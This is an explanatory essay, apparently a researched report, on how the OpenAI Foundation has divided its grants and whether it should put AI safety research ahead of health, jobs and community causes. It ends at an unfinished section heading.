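# Should the OpenAI Foundation put AI safety ahead of other causes?

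## What the OpenAI Foundation is and what it has promised

The OpenAI Foundation ("the Foundation") is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It also makes charitable grants, and on paper it is now the richest charity in the United States. Its stated mission is to "ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", where artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most valuable work. The mission doesn't rank the ways to reach that goal. Grants could serve it by funding research on keeping advanced AI under human control, Alzheimer's research, help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, or help for communities that have no access to it. The Foundation has to choose among these causes, and people disagree about whether AI safety should come first or share the money with the others on equal terms.

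### From research lab to shareholder

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2016 it applied to the US tax authority for charitable status, and it later gave the application to the Associated Press. According to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance*, OpenAI told the authority that it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It did not plan to enter joint ventures with for-profit firms or help develop commercial products. Its assets included a $10 million loan from Altman.

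In 2019 OpenAI changed its plan and set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to pay for research on a larger scale. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI closes $40 billion funding round, largest private tech deal on record* describes it as a capped-profit partnership, which limits what investors can earn. According to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, an Associated Press report, the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and in 2024 it took in $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million.

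By early 2025 OpenAI wanted to replace the partnership with an ordinary share structure, and it had money riding on the change. SoftBank and other investors had agreed to put in $40 billion, but NBC Los Angeles reported that they could cut as much as $10 billion of it if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The plan at that point was to spin the nonprofit out as an independent entity. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, a decision it made after talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In September, Taylor, in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, added that the nonprofit would also get a stake worth more than $100 billion. (Bret Taylor chairs the board.)

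OpenAI completed this restructuring, called the recapitalization, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The operating business became OpenAI Group PBC ("the company" from here on), a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares at closing, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held 47%. All now own the same type of stock.

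The Foundation owns 26% of the company but controls it through special voting and governance rights that it alone holds. These rights let it appoint every director of the company and replace any of them at any time. At closing, the two boards had nearly the same members. Every Foundation director also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, who attends as a non-voting observer. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, the Foundation board committee that oversees safety across OpenAI and can halt model releases. Most of the people who decide on grants therefore also govern the company whose shares fund them.

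The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to get more shares later. It pays out if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the Foundation gets more shares the higher the price is above that mark. The warrant therefore won't help fund grants in the next few years. The recapitalization valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies a company worth about $500 billion. If the share price rose tenfold, the company would be worth about $5 trillion, or more if it had issued new shares by then.

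Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said that questions remained about whether the restructure was fair to the nonprofit and how well the safeguards would work. Fortune (2025) reported a related complaint that profits that should have gone to charitable purposes might go to venture investors, cofounders and employees.

### What the stake is worth

The best figure for the Foundation's size comes from its 2025 tax filing, which The New York Times obtained and reported on 1 December 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the report at length. On 31 December 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity in the company and rights to about $26.8 billion more in shares, a total of about $167 billion. That is more than the Gates Foundation or the Lilly Endowment has, and more than the net assets of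 Harvard University or of the hospitals affiliated with Kaiser Permanente. At the start of 2025 the Foundation had about $14 million on hand.

The $26.8 billion figure is less certain than the $140.2 billion one. These rights are not part of the 26% stake and appear to be the warrant. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes them that way. A right that pays only after a tenfold rise still has some value today because the rise might happen, but any estimate of that value depends heavily on how likely one thinks the rise is.

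The figures in the filing are also nearly a year old, and investors have since valued the company much higher. In November 2026 it closed the first $11 billion of a funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the deal. At that valuation, the Foundation's stake is worth less than $325 billion, or 26% of the total, because the company has sold new shares since the recapitalization, and each sale reduces existing owners' percentage (dilution).

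A rough correction is possible. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* reported. If the $852 billion includes the new money, the new investors bought 122/852 of the company, about 14%, and the Foundation kept

$$26\% \times \left(1 - \tfrac{122}{852}\right) \approx 22.3\%.$$

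Amazon made $35 billion of its investment conditional on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. If OpenAI has issued no shares for that part, the Foundation's stake is nearer 23%. The November round, which could reach $20 billion, lowers it by less than another half a percentage point. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, the holding is worth between $275 billion and $290 billion, excluding the warrant. Stock issued to employees would lower the estimate a little further. The Foundation's shares have therefore roughly doubled in value since the recapitalization, while OpenAI's valuation is two and a half times what it was.

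The Foundation cannot spend any of these sums today, because they are calculated by multiplying the price investors paid for a small part of a private company by all the shares the Foundation owns. To raise cash for grants, the Foundation must sell shares or wait for dividends. A big sale could push the share price down, and the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

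A stock market listing would make selling shares easier, but the company has delayed its plans for one and now expects to list in 2027, Interfax-Ukraine reports. The share price is also uncertain. The company hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the autumn round, according to Hindustan Times, or $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), but cut its target as investors cooled on AI. The Foundation would still be an enormous charity at half the current price, so the uncertainty matters more for how fast it can give than for whether it has a lot to give.

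### The two pledges

The Foundation has made two large public promises. The first came with the recapitalization, when Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced a $25 billion commitment in two areas. One was health and curing diseases, starting with open health datasets and funding for scientists. The other was "technical solutions to AI resilience", which Taylor compared to the cybersecurity industry that grew up to protect banks, hospitals and power grids from online attacks. He gave no timetable or split between the two areas. Fortune saw the pledge partly as an attempt to reduce objections to the restructuring.

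The second promise is smaller and has a deadline. In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programs. He said this included early spending toward the $25 billion commitment, but not all of it counts, because jobs and community programs were not among the two areas he had named in October. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need more than 25 years to fulfil the first pledge, so it presumably intends to speed up.

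By early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars, 凤凰网 reported. In all of 2025 it gave about $41 million. Measured by approvals, it has reached the amount pledged in March ahead of schedule. The $1 billion is about 0.6% of the $167 billion in wealth reported in its tax filing. Taylor announced both pledges without saying how the Foundation would raise the cash.

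The March note also named the people in charge:

- Jacob Trefethen leads Life Sciences and Curing Diseases. He came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker and a major funder of the effective altruism community, where he oversaw more than $500 million in grants to science and health.
- Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads AI Resilience.
- Anna Makanju, previously OpenAI's vice president of global impact, leads the work on AI for civil society and philanthropy, which helps nonprofits and other charitable groups use AI.

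Robert Kaiden became chief financial officer and Jeff Arnold director of operations, and the board was looking for an executive director. Taylor named no head for jobs and economic impact. He wrote that the Foundation had begun talking to unions, economists, small business owners and others, and that it intended to spend "substantial resources" on the most promising ideas. By October 2026 the front page of the OpenAI Foundation's website listed three initial priority programs, one for each of the three program heads he had named, and jobs was not among them. The list may reflect the website's layout more than the budget, but it does mean the four areas in the March pledge are not four equal programs.

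### AI safety and AI Resilience

Much confusion about the Foundation's priorities comes from treating AI Resilience as another name for AI safety. CNA's *OpenAI's nonprofit arm names leaders, plans to spend at least $1 billion* said that Zaremba would lead "the company's AI safety work", which slightly misstates both the employer and the job. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) also has safety in its headline, although the article describes a broader program.

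AI safety, in the narrow sense, is work to prevent severe harm from AI systems. It includes alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and independent testing, in which people outside the developer check what a model can do and how it behaves. It also includes AI governance research, the study of the laws, standards and institutions that could keep advanced AI safe. People in the field worry most about loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems.

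AI Resilience is the Foundation's own program, and its first three areas are biosecurity, AI model safety, and AI's effects on children and young people. Only AI model safety clearly matches the narrow definition. In the March note, Taylor described it as support for independent testing and evaluation, stronger industry standards, and basic research that helps prevent safety problems or catch them early.

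Some of the rest of the program deals with dangers that need not involve AI. Taylor's description of biosecurity includes preparing for natural outbreaks, so the Foundation could pay for a system that detects a new flu strain and count it as AI Resilience. Other parts deal with harms from AI that are real but of a different kind, such as a chatbot that is bad for a teenager's mental health. The hardest borderline case is probably defense against a disease that someone designs with the help of AI. That work reduces severe harm from AI, but it does so by protecting society, without changing the AI system. It would also be worth doing if AI had nothing to do with the outbreak. It therefore makes sense to count it as resilience rather than AI safety, though someone who cares mainly about the number of lives at risk might reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

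Public accounts of what resilience covers have also varied. Fortune described the October pledge as covering disruptions from AI "including potential widespread job loss", whereas Taylor had written about technical solutions. By March the Foundation had put jobs in a separate area.

The Foundation promised $25 billion to health and AI resilience together, with no minimum for either. It could keep that promise by spending most of the money on medical research and most of the rest on biosecurity and child protection, leaving very little for alignment, independent testing or governance research.

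## How the grants have been divided so far

Between April and November 2026 the Foundation announced commitments worth about $875 million. Health got the largest share, about 37%. About 15% was for AI Resilience, the only program that covers AI safety. As of early November the Foundation had not published the recipients of that 15% or the split among the program's four areas, so the amount for AI safety in the narrow sense is unknown.

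### The first grants

In 2024 AI safety had a larger share of a tiny budget. The nonprofit gave away $7.6 million that year, Observer reported, including $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, since disbanded, and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on superalignment, OpenAI's term for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. The two grants made up 26% of the total. That percentage doesn't mean much on a budget this small, since one more grant of similar size would have moved it by several points.

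The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million in 2025, almost all of it to community groups, which left little or nothing for AI safety. The community grants came from the People-First AI Fund. OpenAI promised $50 million for the fund in July 2025, in response to recommendations from a commission it had convened to advise it on how to pursue its mission, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* (2025). Nearly 3,000 organizations applied, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, and 208 of them shared $40.5 million in December, an average of about $195,000 each. Their work includes technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

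The Foundation awarded the remaining $9.5 million in spring 2026 and named six recipients. Five of them work in health:

- CareMessage sends health information to low-income patients by text message.
- Dollar For helps patients get hospital bills forgiven.
- Every Cure looks for new uses for approved drugs.
- The Manton Center at Boston Children's Hospital diagnoses rare diseases.
- OCHIN helps rural and community clinics use digital tools.

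The sixth, the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, will train local reporters to use AI. The fund is meant for communities, but it spent much of its second round on health, which is one reason to be careful with totals based on program names.

### The large programs of 2026

The Foundation's 2026 announcements total about 20 times what it gave in 2025. The first big one came in April, when Trefethen wrote in *AI for Alzheimer's* that the Foundation was finalizing more than $100 million in grants to six research institutions. He named several collaborators but did not say how much each would get. The Arc Institute will study how genetic and environmental risks affect lab-grown brain tissue, and the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington will use AI to design possible drugs. Other work includes tests to detect Alzheimer's and open datasets on what existing compounds do.

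In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced the second life sciences program, which provides more than $125 million for scientific datasets that any researcher can use. Recipients include OpenADMET, which will collect data on how the body absorbs and distributes drugs; CTD Commons, which will try to obtain and publish the regulatory files of failed drug programs; and the University of North Carolina, which will measure the targets on tumor cells that personalized cancer vaccines have to hit.

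The largest single commitment is for jobs and the economy. In May the Foundation set aside an initial $250 million, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*. The money is for research on the labor market, support for workers who lose jobs to AI, and new ways to share the economic gains. The Foundation plans to run some of the work itself, so not all of the $250 million will become grants. It named no recipients at the time and said it would announce the first projects later in the year.

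In August, Makanju launched her program, AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy, with $100 million for the Common Health Coalition, a US network of health organizations. The coalition will use AI tools to find hepatitis C patients who have dropped out of care, and its first goal is to double cure rates in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts. The commitment is as large as the two People-First funds combined, which made more than 370 grants.

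Makanju's team added $60 million in September for weather and crop disease forecasts. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* names six recipients, which hope to reach 100 million farmers in Asia and East Africa over three years. The University of Chicago and UC Berkeley will help national weather agencies make the forecasts. Precision Development and Digital Green will send them to farmers, AIM for Scale will look for long-term funding, and the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center will forecast wheat disease.

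On 21 September the Foundation also joined a coalition for voice and language AI. Its 60 members, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, aim to enable 3.4 billion speakers of poorly served languages to use AI in those languages within five years. Each member contributes its own resources, but the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) gives no amount for the OpenAI Foundation.

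The second People-First fund awarded $50 million on 1 October. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 grantees in community services, arts and local journalism, who received an average of about $307,000. The Foundation had announced the $50 million in the spring, before it chose the grantees, so anyone adding up its press releases could easily count it twice. The most recent commitment is Cities Deliver, a $50 million program with the Rockefeller Foundation from November. If Rockefeller pays part of that, the OpenAI Foundation's contribution is smaller.

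| Date | Commitment | Amount | Cause | Recipients | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | All grants that year | $7.6 million | Mixed, including $1.95 million for AI safety | AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, UC Berkeley, others | Paid |
| 2025 | All grants that year | About $41 million | Communities | More than 200 groups, including 208 in the People-First AI Fund | Paid |
| Spring 2026 | People-First AI Fund, second wave | $9.5 million | Health, journalism | CareMessage, Dollar For, Every Cure, Manton Center, OCHIN, Lenfest Institute | Announced |
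| April 2026 | AI for Alzheimer's | More than $100 million | Health | Six research institutions; collaborators include the Arc Institute and the Institute for Protein Design | Announced before final approval |
| May 2026 | Jobs and Economic Futures | $250 million | Jobs and the economy | None named at launch | Announced |
| 1 June 2026 | AI Resilience | More than $130 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people | Unpublished as of early November | Announced before final approval |
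| 13 August 2026 | Hepatitis C care | $100 million | Health | Common Health Coalition | Announced |
| 10 September 2026 | Farm forecasting | $60 million over three years | Access to AI | Six organizations | Announced |
| 15 September 2026 | Public Data for Health | More than $125 million | Health | OpenADMET, CTD Commons, University of North Carolina, others | Announced |
| 21 September 2026 | Voice and language AI | No amount found | Access to AI | No grantees found | Announced |
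| 1 October 2026 | People-First AI Fund, 2026 round | $50 million | Communities | 163 US nonprofits | Announced |
| November 2026 | Cities Deliver, with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50 million | Communities | No grantees found | Announced |

The 2026 rows add up to $874.5 million, taking each "more than" figure at its minimum and leaving out voice AI. Health accounts for $325 million (37%), jobs for $250 million (29%), communities and access to AI for $169.5 million (19%), and AI Resilience for $130 million (15%). The communities figure includes the $9.5 million spring round, although most of that round's recipients work in health.

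The shares depend on how the hepatitis C work is classified. Most people would call it health spending, but the Foundation runs it through its civil society program. If it counts as community work, communities receive the largest share, at 31%, and health falls to 26%. AI Resilience stays at 15% either way.

### Grants from the company

The table leaves out the company's own grants. In April 2026 the company announced a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows receive a stipend, access to the company's models and technical support, according to Waters (2026) in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*. In August the company gave $1 million to 14 policy projects, according to Chalfant (2026) in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*. The recipients include the American Enterprise Institute and the Nuclear Threat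 Initiative. Some of the projects overlap with the Foundation's jobs program. For example, one think tank plans to design "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*.

The two sources of money are easy to mix up because news reports often call both of them OpenAI. Bloomberg Government, for instance, described the December 2025 grants as the AI company's largest outside philanthropic commitment. In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it was a separate nonprofit corporation that operates independently of the company. The fellowship is the most likely source of error in a count of AI safety grants, because it pays for the kind of outside research that the Foundation says it wants to support.

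### What is known about the AI Resilience money

The Foundation announced the program's first grants on 1 June, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026), which relayed a post by Altman. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, wrote that the Foundation was working to finalize more than $130 million in grants and would share them publicly "soon". He divided the program into four areas, adding cybersecurity to the three Taylor named in March, but gave no amount for any of them.

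Five months later, the list was still missing. The ten latest posts on the OpenAI Foundation's news page in early November covered topics including farm forecasts, voice AI, health data, community grants and help for cities, but none announced AI Resilience grantees. Contracts may have taken longer than planned, or biosecurity and cybersecurity recipients may prefer not to publicize their work. Without the list, outsiders can't check whether any particular alignment lab, testing organization or governance institute got money.

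When the Foundation advertised for staff in August, it gave four examples of work it was already supporting. Only one, detecting new biological threats, clearly belongs to AI Resilience. That suggests some of the $130 million was going to biosecurity, but four examples in a recruitment notice are poor evidence of how the Foundation divided it.

Cash grants may also be only part of the program. The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources* describes a team under Lennart Heim that will supply grantees with computing power and access to AI models. One of the new employees would negotiate with the company for model access. For a small research group that tests large AI models, this help could be worth as much as a grant. Future totals for AI safety will therefore depend partly on whether the Foundation counts it, and at what price. If the Foundation values computing time at the company's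 list price, for example, it could report a large contribution that cost much less to provide.

### How large the AI safety share is

Without a published split, the narrow AI safety share has to be a range. Let $s$ be the fraction of the AI Resilience money that goes to model safety. Then

$$\text{AI safety share} = s \times \frac{130}{874.5} \approx 0.149\,s.$$

Model safety's share of what the Foundation has announced could range from zero, if it received none of this money, to 14.9%, if it received all of it. An equal split among the four areas would give it $32.5 million, or 3.7%.

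No evidence supports an equal split. The real figure could be lower, because Zaremba's biosecurity plans include protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures, which can cost far more than research papers. It could also be higher, because he called the technical alignment problem "critical" and central to the Foundation's work. But the narrow share would reach 10% only if model safety received about two thirds of the program's money.

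| What counts as AI safety | Amount | Share of announced money |
|---|---|---|
| Model safety, if the four areas got equal amounts | $32.5 million | 3.7% |
| Model safety, if it got half the program | $65 million | 7.4% |
| Model safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity, if the four areas got equal amounts | $97.5 million | 11.1% |
| All of AI Resilience | $130 million | 14.9% |
| All of AI Resilience plus the jobs program | $380 million | 43.5% |

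The last row follows the Foundation's own language. Zaremba wrote in a footnote that the economic effects of AI belong to the broader resilience agenda and that the Foundation made them a separate program because of their scale. The job advertisement also lists the future of the economy among the team's subjects. A spokesperson could therefore be right that over 40% of the money goes to making society resilient to AI, and a critic could be right that less than 4% of the same grants goes to AI safety.

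The definition matters less for the $25 billion pledge, which covers only life sciences and AI Resilience. The Foundation has announced about $355 million in those two programs, or 1.4% of the pledge, and 37% of that is for AI Resilience. Model safety would account for 9% if AI Resilience's four areas got equal amounts. The division so far would seem somewhat lopsided to someone who took the October 2025 pledge as a promise to split the money roughly evenly between curing diseases and protecting society from AI, but people who took it as a promise about AI safety would have much more reason to be disappointed.

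### How much is approved and how much is paid

All of these shares are based on announced amounts. The only figures for approved and paid money are 凤凰网's totals of $1 billion approved over eight months and several hundred million dollars paid. The $1 billion figure most likely came from the Foundation itself, because the 2025 tax filing can't cover grants approved between April and December 2026.

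The total of about $1 billion fits the announcements reasonably well. The Foundation announced its Alzheimer's grants in April, eight months before December, and its commitments since then come to $874.5 million. Some of the remaining $125 million or so could be for voice AI, and some could come from the three commitments announced only as "more than" a given amount. AI Resilience may also have approved more grants since June, as Zaremba had said that more were coming.

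The Foundation announced the jobs program's $250 million as a budget, and the board may not have approved specific grants from it by December. If the board had approved none, the other announcements would total $624.5 million, leaving about $375 million of the $1 billion unexplained. The $1 billion figure is therefore plausible, but the public announcements aren't enough to confirm it.

The unexplained money also affects the AI safety share. The $130 million for AI Resilience is 13% of $1 billion. If the unexplained $125 million also went to AI Resilience, its share would be about 26%. If the jobs money is not in the total, the unexplained amount is $375 million, and AI Resilience's share would be about half if it received all of that. This last case is unlikely, because the Foundation would have had to keep quiet about its largest program while publicizing much smaller ones. Still, a few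 large unannounced grants could raise AI Resilience's share well above 15%.

Even less is known about payments. The Foundation has paid out "several hundred million", which could be a quarter of the approved money or more than half of it. Funders usually pay multi-year grants, such as the farm forecasting grants, in installments, so a gap between approval and payment is normal. The Foundation has published no payments by program, so the share of the money paid out in 2026 that went to AI safety can't be calculated, even on the widest definition.

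## The case for putting AI safety first

People who want the Foundation to put AI safety first argue mainly from what the charity is for. Different people supply different parts of the argument, and most of them were writing about OpenAI's restructuring, not its grants. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025), attacked the recapitalization in his newsletter on AI. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) came out six months earlier, with signatures from ten former OpenAI employees, three Nobel laureates and staff of the advocacy group Encode. Together with a few others, they provide most of an argument with five premises:

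1. The mission is about AGI, and AGI benefits nobody if it goes catastrophically wrong. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, wrote that OpenAI must first prepare for what AGI could do: "Only then can we ensure AGI benefits all humanity."
2. Safety work receives little money relative to what is at stake.
3. Safety work loses value once powerful AI systems exist, while disease research keeps its value. Mowshowitz wrote that $25 billion "can move needles" if the Foundation spends it soon.
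4. Health already has large funders, whereas OpenAI's founders set up this charity for AGI. Mowshowitz called curing disease a "generally worthy cause that is highly off mission".
5. A charity that got its wealth from building AI owes most to the people whom AI puts at risk.

### Safety before benefits

Leike wrote those words in 2024, as he was leaving OpenAI. He was addressing the company, and Fast Company Middle East reported that he said it had to become "a safety-first AGI company". OpenAI's leaders have said similar things. The open letter quotes Greg Brockman, the company's president, saying in 2019 that the true mission was for AGI to go well, whoever builds it. Altman signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It would be awkward for the Foundation to dismiss the danger as something only outsiders believe in.

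The argument is that every other benefit depends on safety. Alzheimer's drugs, job training and farm forecasts help no one if a catastrophe leaves nobody to use them. But this doesn't show that safety should get the money. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything. A medical grant whose benefits all come later then loses 10% of its expected value, which is a fairly small discount. Safety grants do more good only if they can lower that 10%. If $1 billion of safety work reduced it to 9.9%, the gain would be a thousandth of everything people stand to lose, which could easily exceed what $1 billion of medical research achieves.

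The case also depends on the size of the risk, which Leike has put anywhere from 10% to 90%. Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) treats such scenarios as unlikely and favors defenses that help on AI's current path, such as better cybersecurity and biosecurity.

The second premise is that AI safety is neglected, meaning that it receives little money or effort relative to the size of the problem. If a field has had little money, its best projects may still need a funder. The Counterfactual, a blog that published a plan for the Foundation's money in 2026, reports that the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety, spent $310,000. That is a ratio of about 340 to 1, although it compares a whole industry with one organization. The field is also short of people who can give money away. The blog estimates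 that there are 30 to 60 grantmakers in all of AI safety.

A large AI Resilience budget wouldn't necessarily fill this gap. Mowshowitz guessed that resilience would get about $12 billion of the $25 billion pledge, but he thought most resilience work, though worth doing, was unlikely to decide whether AGI goes well. He also noted that Altman had described resilience as covering technical safety, economic impact, cybersecurity "and much more", so the Foundation could spend the money on almost anything. His complaint depends on the narrow definition of AI safety. Someone who thinks society can withstand most of what AI does to it will see the same $12 billion as a very large safety budget.

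### Why the money should come early

Safety research does the most good before companies build systems that people can't correct. Once such systems exist, research is too late if one escapes control and less needed if they turn out to be safe. Disease research has no such deadline, because a treatment discovered in 2040 will still help everyone who gets the disease after that. AI may also make the discovery much cheaper by then.

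OpenAI's own forecasts strengthen the argument. Altman said in January 2025 that companies would probably develop AGI during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. A new drug often takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory to patients. On Altman's schedule, most of the drug research that the Foundation funds today would not help patients until after AGI arrives. That research would never help them if AGI went badly, and it might prove unnecessary if AGI went well, because AGI might find the same drugs.

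The people who want fast spending don't make this comparison with medicine. Mowshowitz wrote that the $25 billion would count for much less if the Foundation spent it slowly, as an endowment. According to Pathways AI, almost all existing donors in the area think money does more good if it is spent sooner, because AI is moving fast. Both are arguments for spending quickly, which a health funder could also accept.

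The premise also understates the harm of waiting for a cure. A cure discovered in 2040 won't help people who die of Alzheimer's in 2035. Powerful AI will probably arrive gradually, and safety research will probably keep mattering because each new model will need testing. AI may make that work cheaper too.

Even if the premise is right, it supports funding safety before other causes, but not necessarily giving it more money. With the $167 billion reported in its 2025 tax filing, for example, the Foundation could spend $20 billion on safety over the next five years and most of the rest on disease afterwards, so health would still receive several times as much as safety.

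### The comparative-advantage argument

A funder has a comparative advantage where its money adds the most to what others would have done anyway. This can favor a cause that looks worse on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $100 million Alzheimer's program does 10 units of good and a $100 million safety program does 8. If other funders would have paid for 60% of the Alzheimer's program but only 10% of the safety program, the Foundation's money adds

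$$10 \times (1 - 0.6) = 4 \quad\text{units in health and}\quad 8 \times (1 - 0.1) = 7.2 \quad\text{in safety.}$$

Health does have rich funders. The Gates Foundation has $77.6 billion in assets, according to Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world’s richest charities. Now what?* (2026), and drug companies can sell the treatments they develop. But this doesn't prove that good health projects already have enough money. The number that matters is the 60% in the example, which will vary a lot between projects.

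The open letter opposed OpenAI's plan, since abandoned, to spin off the nonprofit, which would then have worked on health care, education and science. It compared this to a charity founded to make nuclear technology safe selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pursue other good causes. The letter argued that the resulting foundation would not advance OpenAI's "specific charitable purpose", however much good it did. The analogy applies less well now because the Foundation kept control, but the objection to a charity founded for one purpose spending its money on another remains.

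Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced, the Foundation also has access to the company's models, research and employees, which other charities don't have. Someone looking for dangerous behavior may need to study a model before its release, whereas a biologist can often use the version that everyone can buy. The Foundation is in an unusually good position to arrange early access.

The OpenAI Foundation is in an unusually bad position to be impartial about the results of safety research. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), signed by former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, lawyers and an Encode staff member, warned that OpenAI might be biased against safety research that finds risks in its own models, because the findings could cost it money. The Foundation is also currently better staffed for health than for AI safety. Trefethen arrived as an experienced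 health grantmaker, while the Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* advertises for a "founding grantmaker". A good hire would fix the staffing problem but not the conflict of interest.

### What the Foundation owes

The premise about debt has the least support from named critics. Vox came close to supporting it when it wrote that the restructuring had in effect forced OpenAI to put a number on what it owed the public. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Mowshowitz quotes, said humanity had given up "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars" in the deal. But both were talking about money the public lost when OpenAI changed its structure, and the Foundation could repay that kind of debt with cures, cash or anything else people value.

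The case for AI safety also depends on the principle that whoever creates a danger should pay to reduce it before paying for other good things. Most people would agree that a chemical company should stop its tanks from leaking before it builds the town a concert hall. By the same principle, the Foundation should deal with harms from AI before it funds Alzheimer's research.

It is harder to see why loss of control should come first among those harms. When the Foundation announced its $1 billion plan, Fortune (2026) reported that communities were worried about data centers raising electricity costs and that lawsuits accused chatbots of worsening mental health crises. The people in these communities and lawsuits are exposed to AI's risks too, and some say it has already harmed them. Putting loss of control first also requires judging that the worst possible harm matters most, even if it is less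 certain. Someone could accept the whole argument about debt but reject that judgment, and spend the money on workers and communities.

### Some, most or nearly all

"Prioritize AI safety" can mean that safety should get some of the money, the largest share of it, or nearly all of it. People often defend the modest claim and then draw the ambitious conclusion. The three claims depend on different premises:

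| Claim | Premises it needs | What it means for the $25 billion pledge | Closest supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: some money | Safety is part of the mission (1) and has good projects without funding (2) | A meaningful amount | The Foundation, Not for Private Gain |
| Middle: the largest share | The same two, and the Foundation's money adds more in safety than elsewhere (4) | More than $12.5 billion, if health gets the rest | Probably Mowshowitz |
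| Strong: nearly all | All of the above, other causes have almost no claim on the money, and results per dollar hold up as spending grows | Well over $20 billion | The Counterfactual, with a broad definition of safety |

The claim that safety money loses value with time (3) makes each version more urgent but doesn't determine how much of the foundation's money should go to safety. The claim about debt (5) supports the middle and strong versions over spending on health, though it could also support a larger jobs program.

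Almost no one opposes the weak version of the case, that the Foundation should fund some AI safety work. It already has a model safety program. The critics who wrote the November 2025 statement called the Foundation's giving plans "laudable" if it executes them well, and they welcomed the clearer focus on problems related to AI safety. They didn't ask for a particular share, so they shouldn't be counted as supporters of safety getting most of the money. They had earlier objected to a plan with no safety in it. Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote the statement, said in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025) that, as he read it, OpenAI's December 2024 announcement didn't mention AI safety at all.

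The middle version would require a big change. The $325 million announced for health in 2026 is two and a half times the whole AI Resilience budget, and ten times what model safety would get if that budget were split equally. Mowshowitz probably supports this version, since he wrote that technical safety work could be among "the most important charitable initiatives in the world", but he didn't say what share of the funding it should get.

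Another problem with the strong version is that results per dollar usually fall as a field gets more money, because the first grants go to the best projects and later ones to weaker projects. At some point the next dollar does more good in a hospital, even if the first dollar spent on safety did far more good than any health grant. The middle version can still be right if the decline is slow enough, but the strong version is right only if there is almost no decline over billions of dollars.

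The Counterfactual's essay comes closest to defending the strong version of this case. It was written for podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* (2026), which asked what people would do if they ran the Foundation. The essay concedes that AI safety research can't absorb billions. It proposes spending the money on mass media, movement building and political campaigns, and then on training grantmakers and hiring senior researchers away from AI companies at salaries of $500,000 to $1 million. Its proposed coalition includes people angry about polluting data centers, job losses and military AI, so much of the spending would fall outside AI safety, narrowly defined. US tax law also bars charities like the Foundation from funding election campaigns. The strong version therefore looks hard to defend unless one defines AI safety very broadly.

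### Don't AI companies already pay for safety research?

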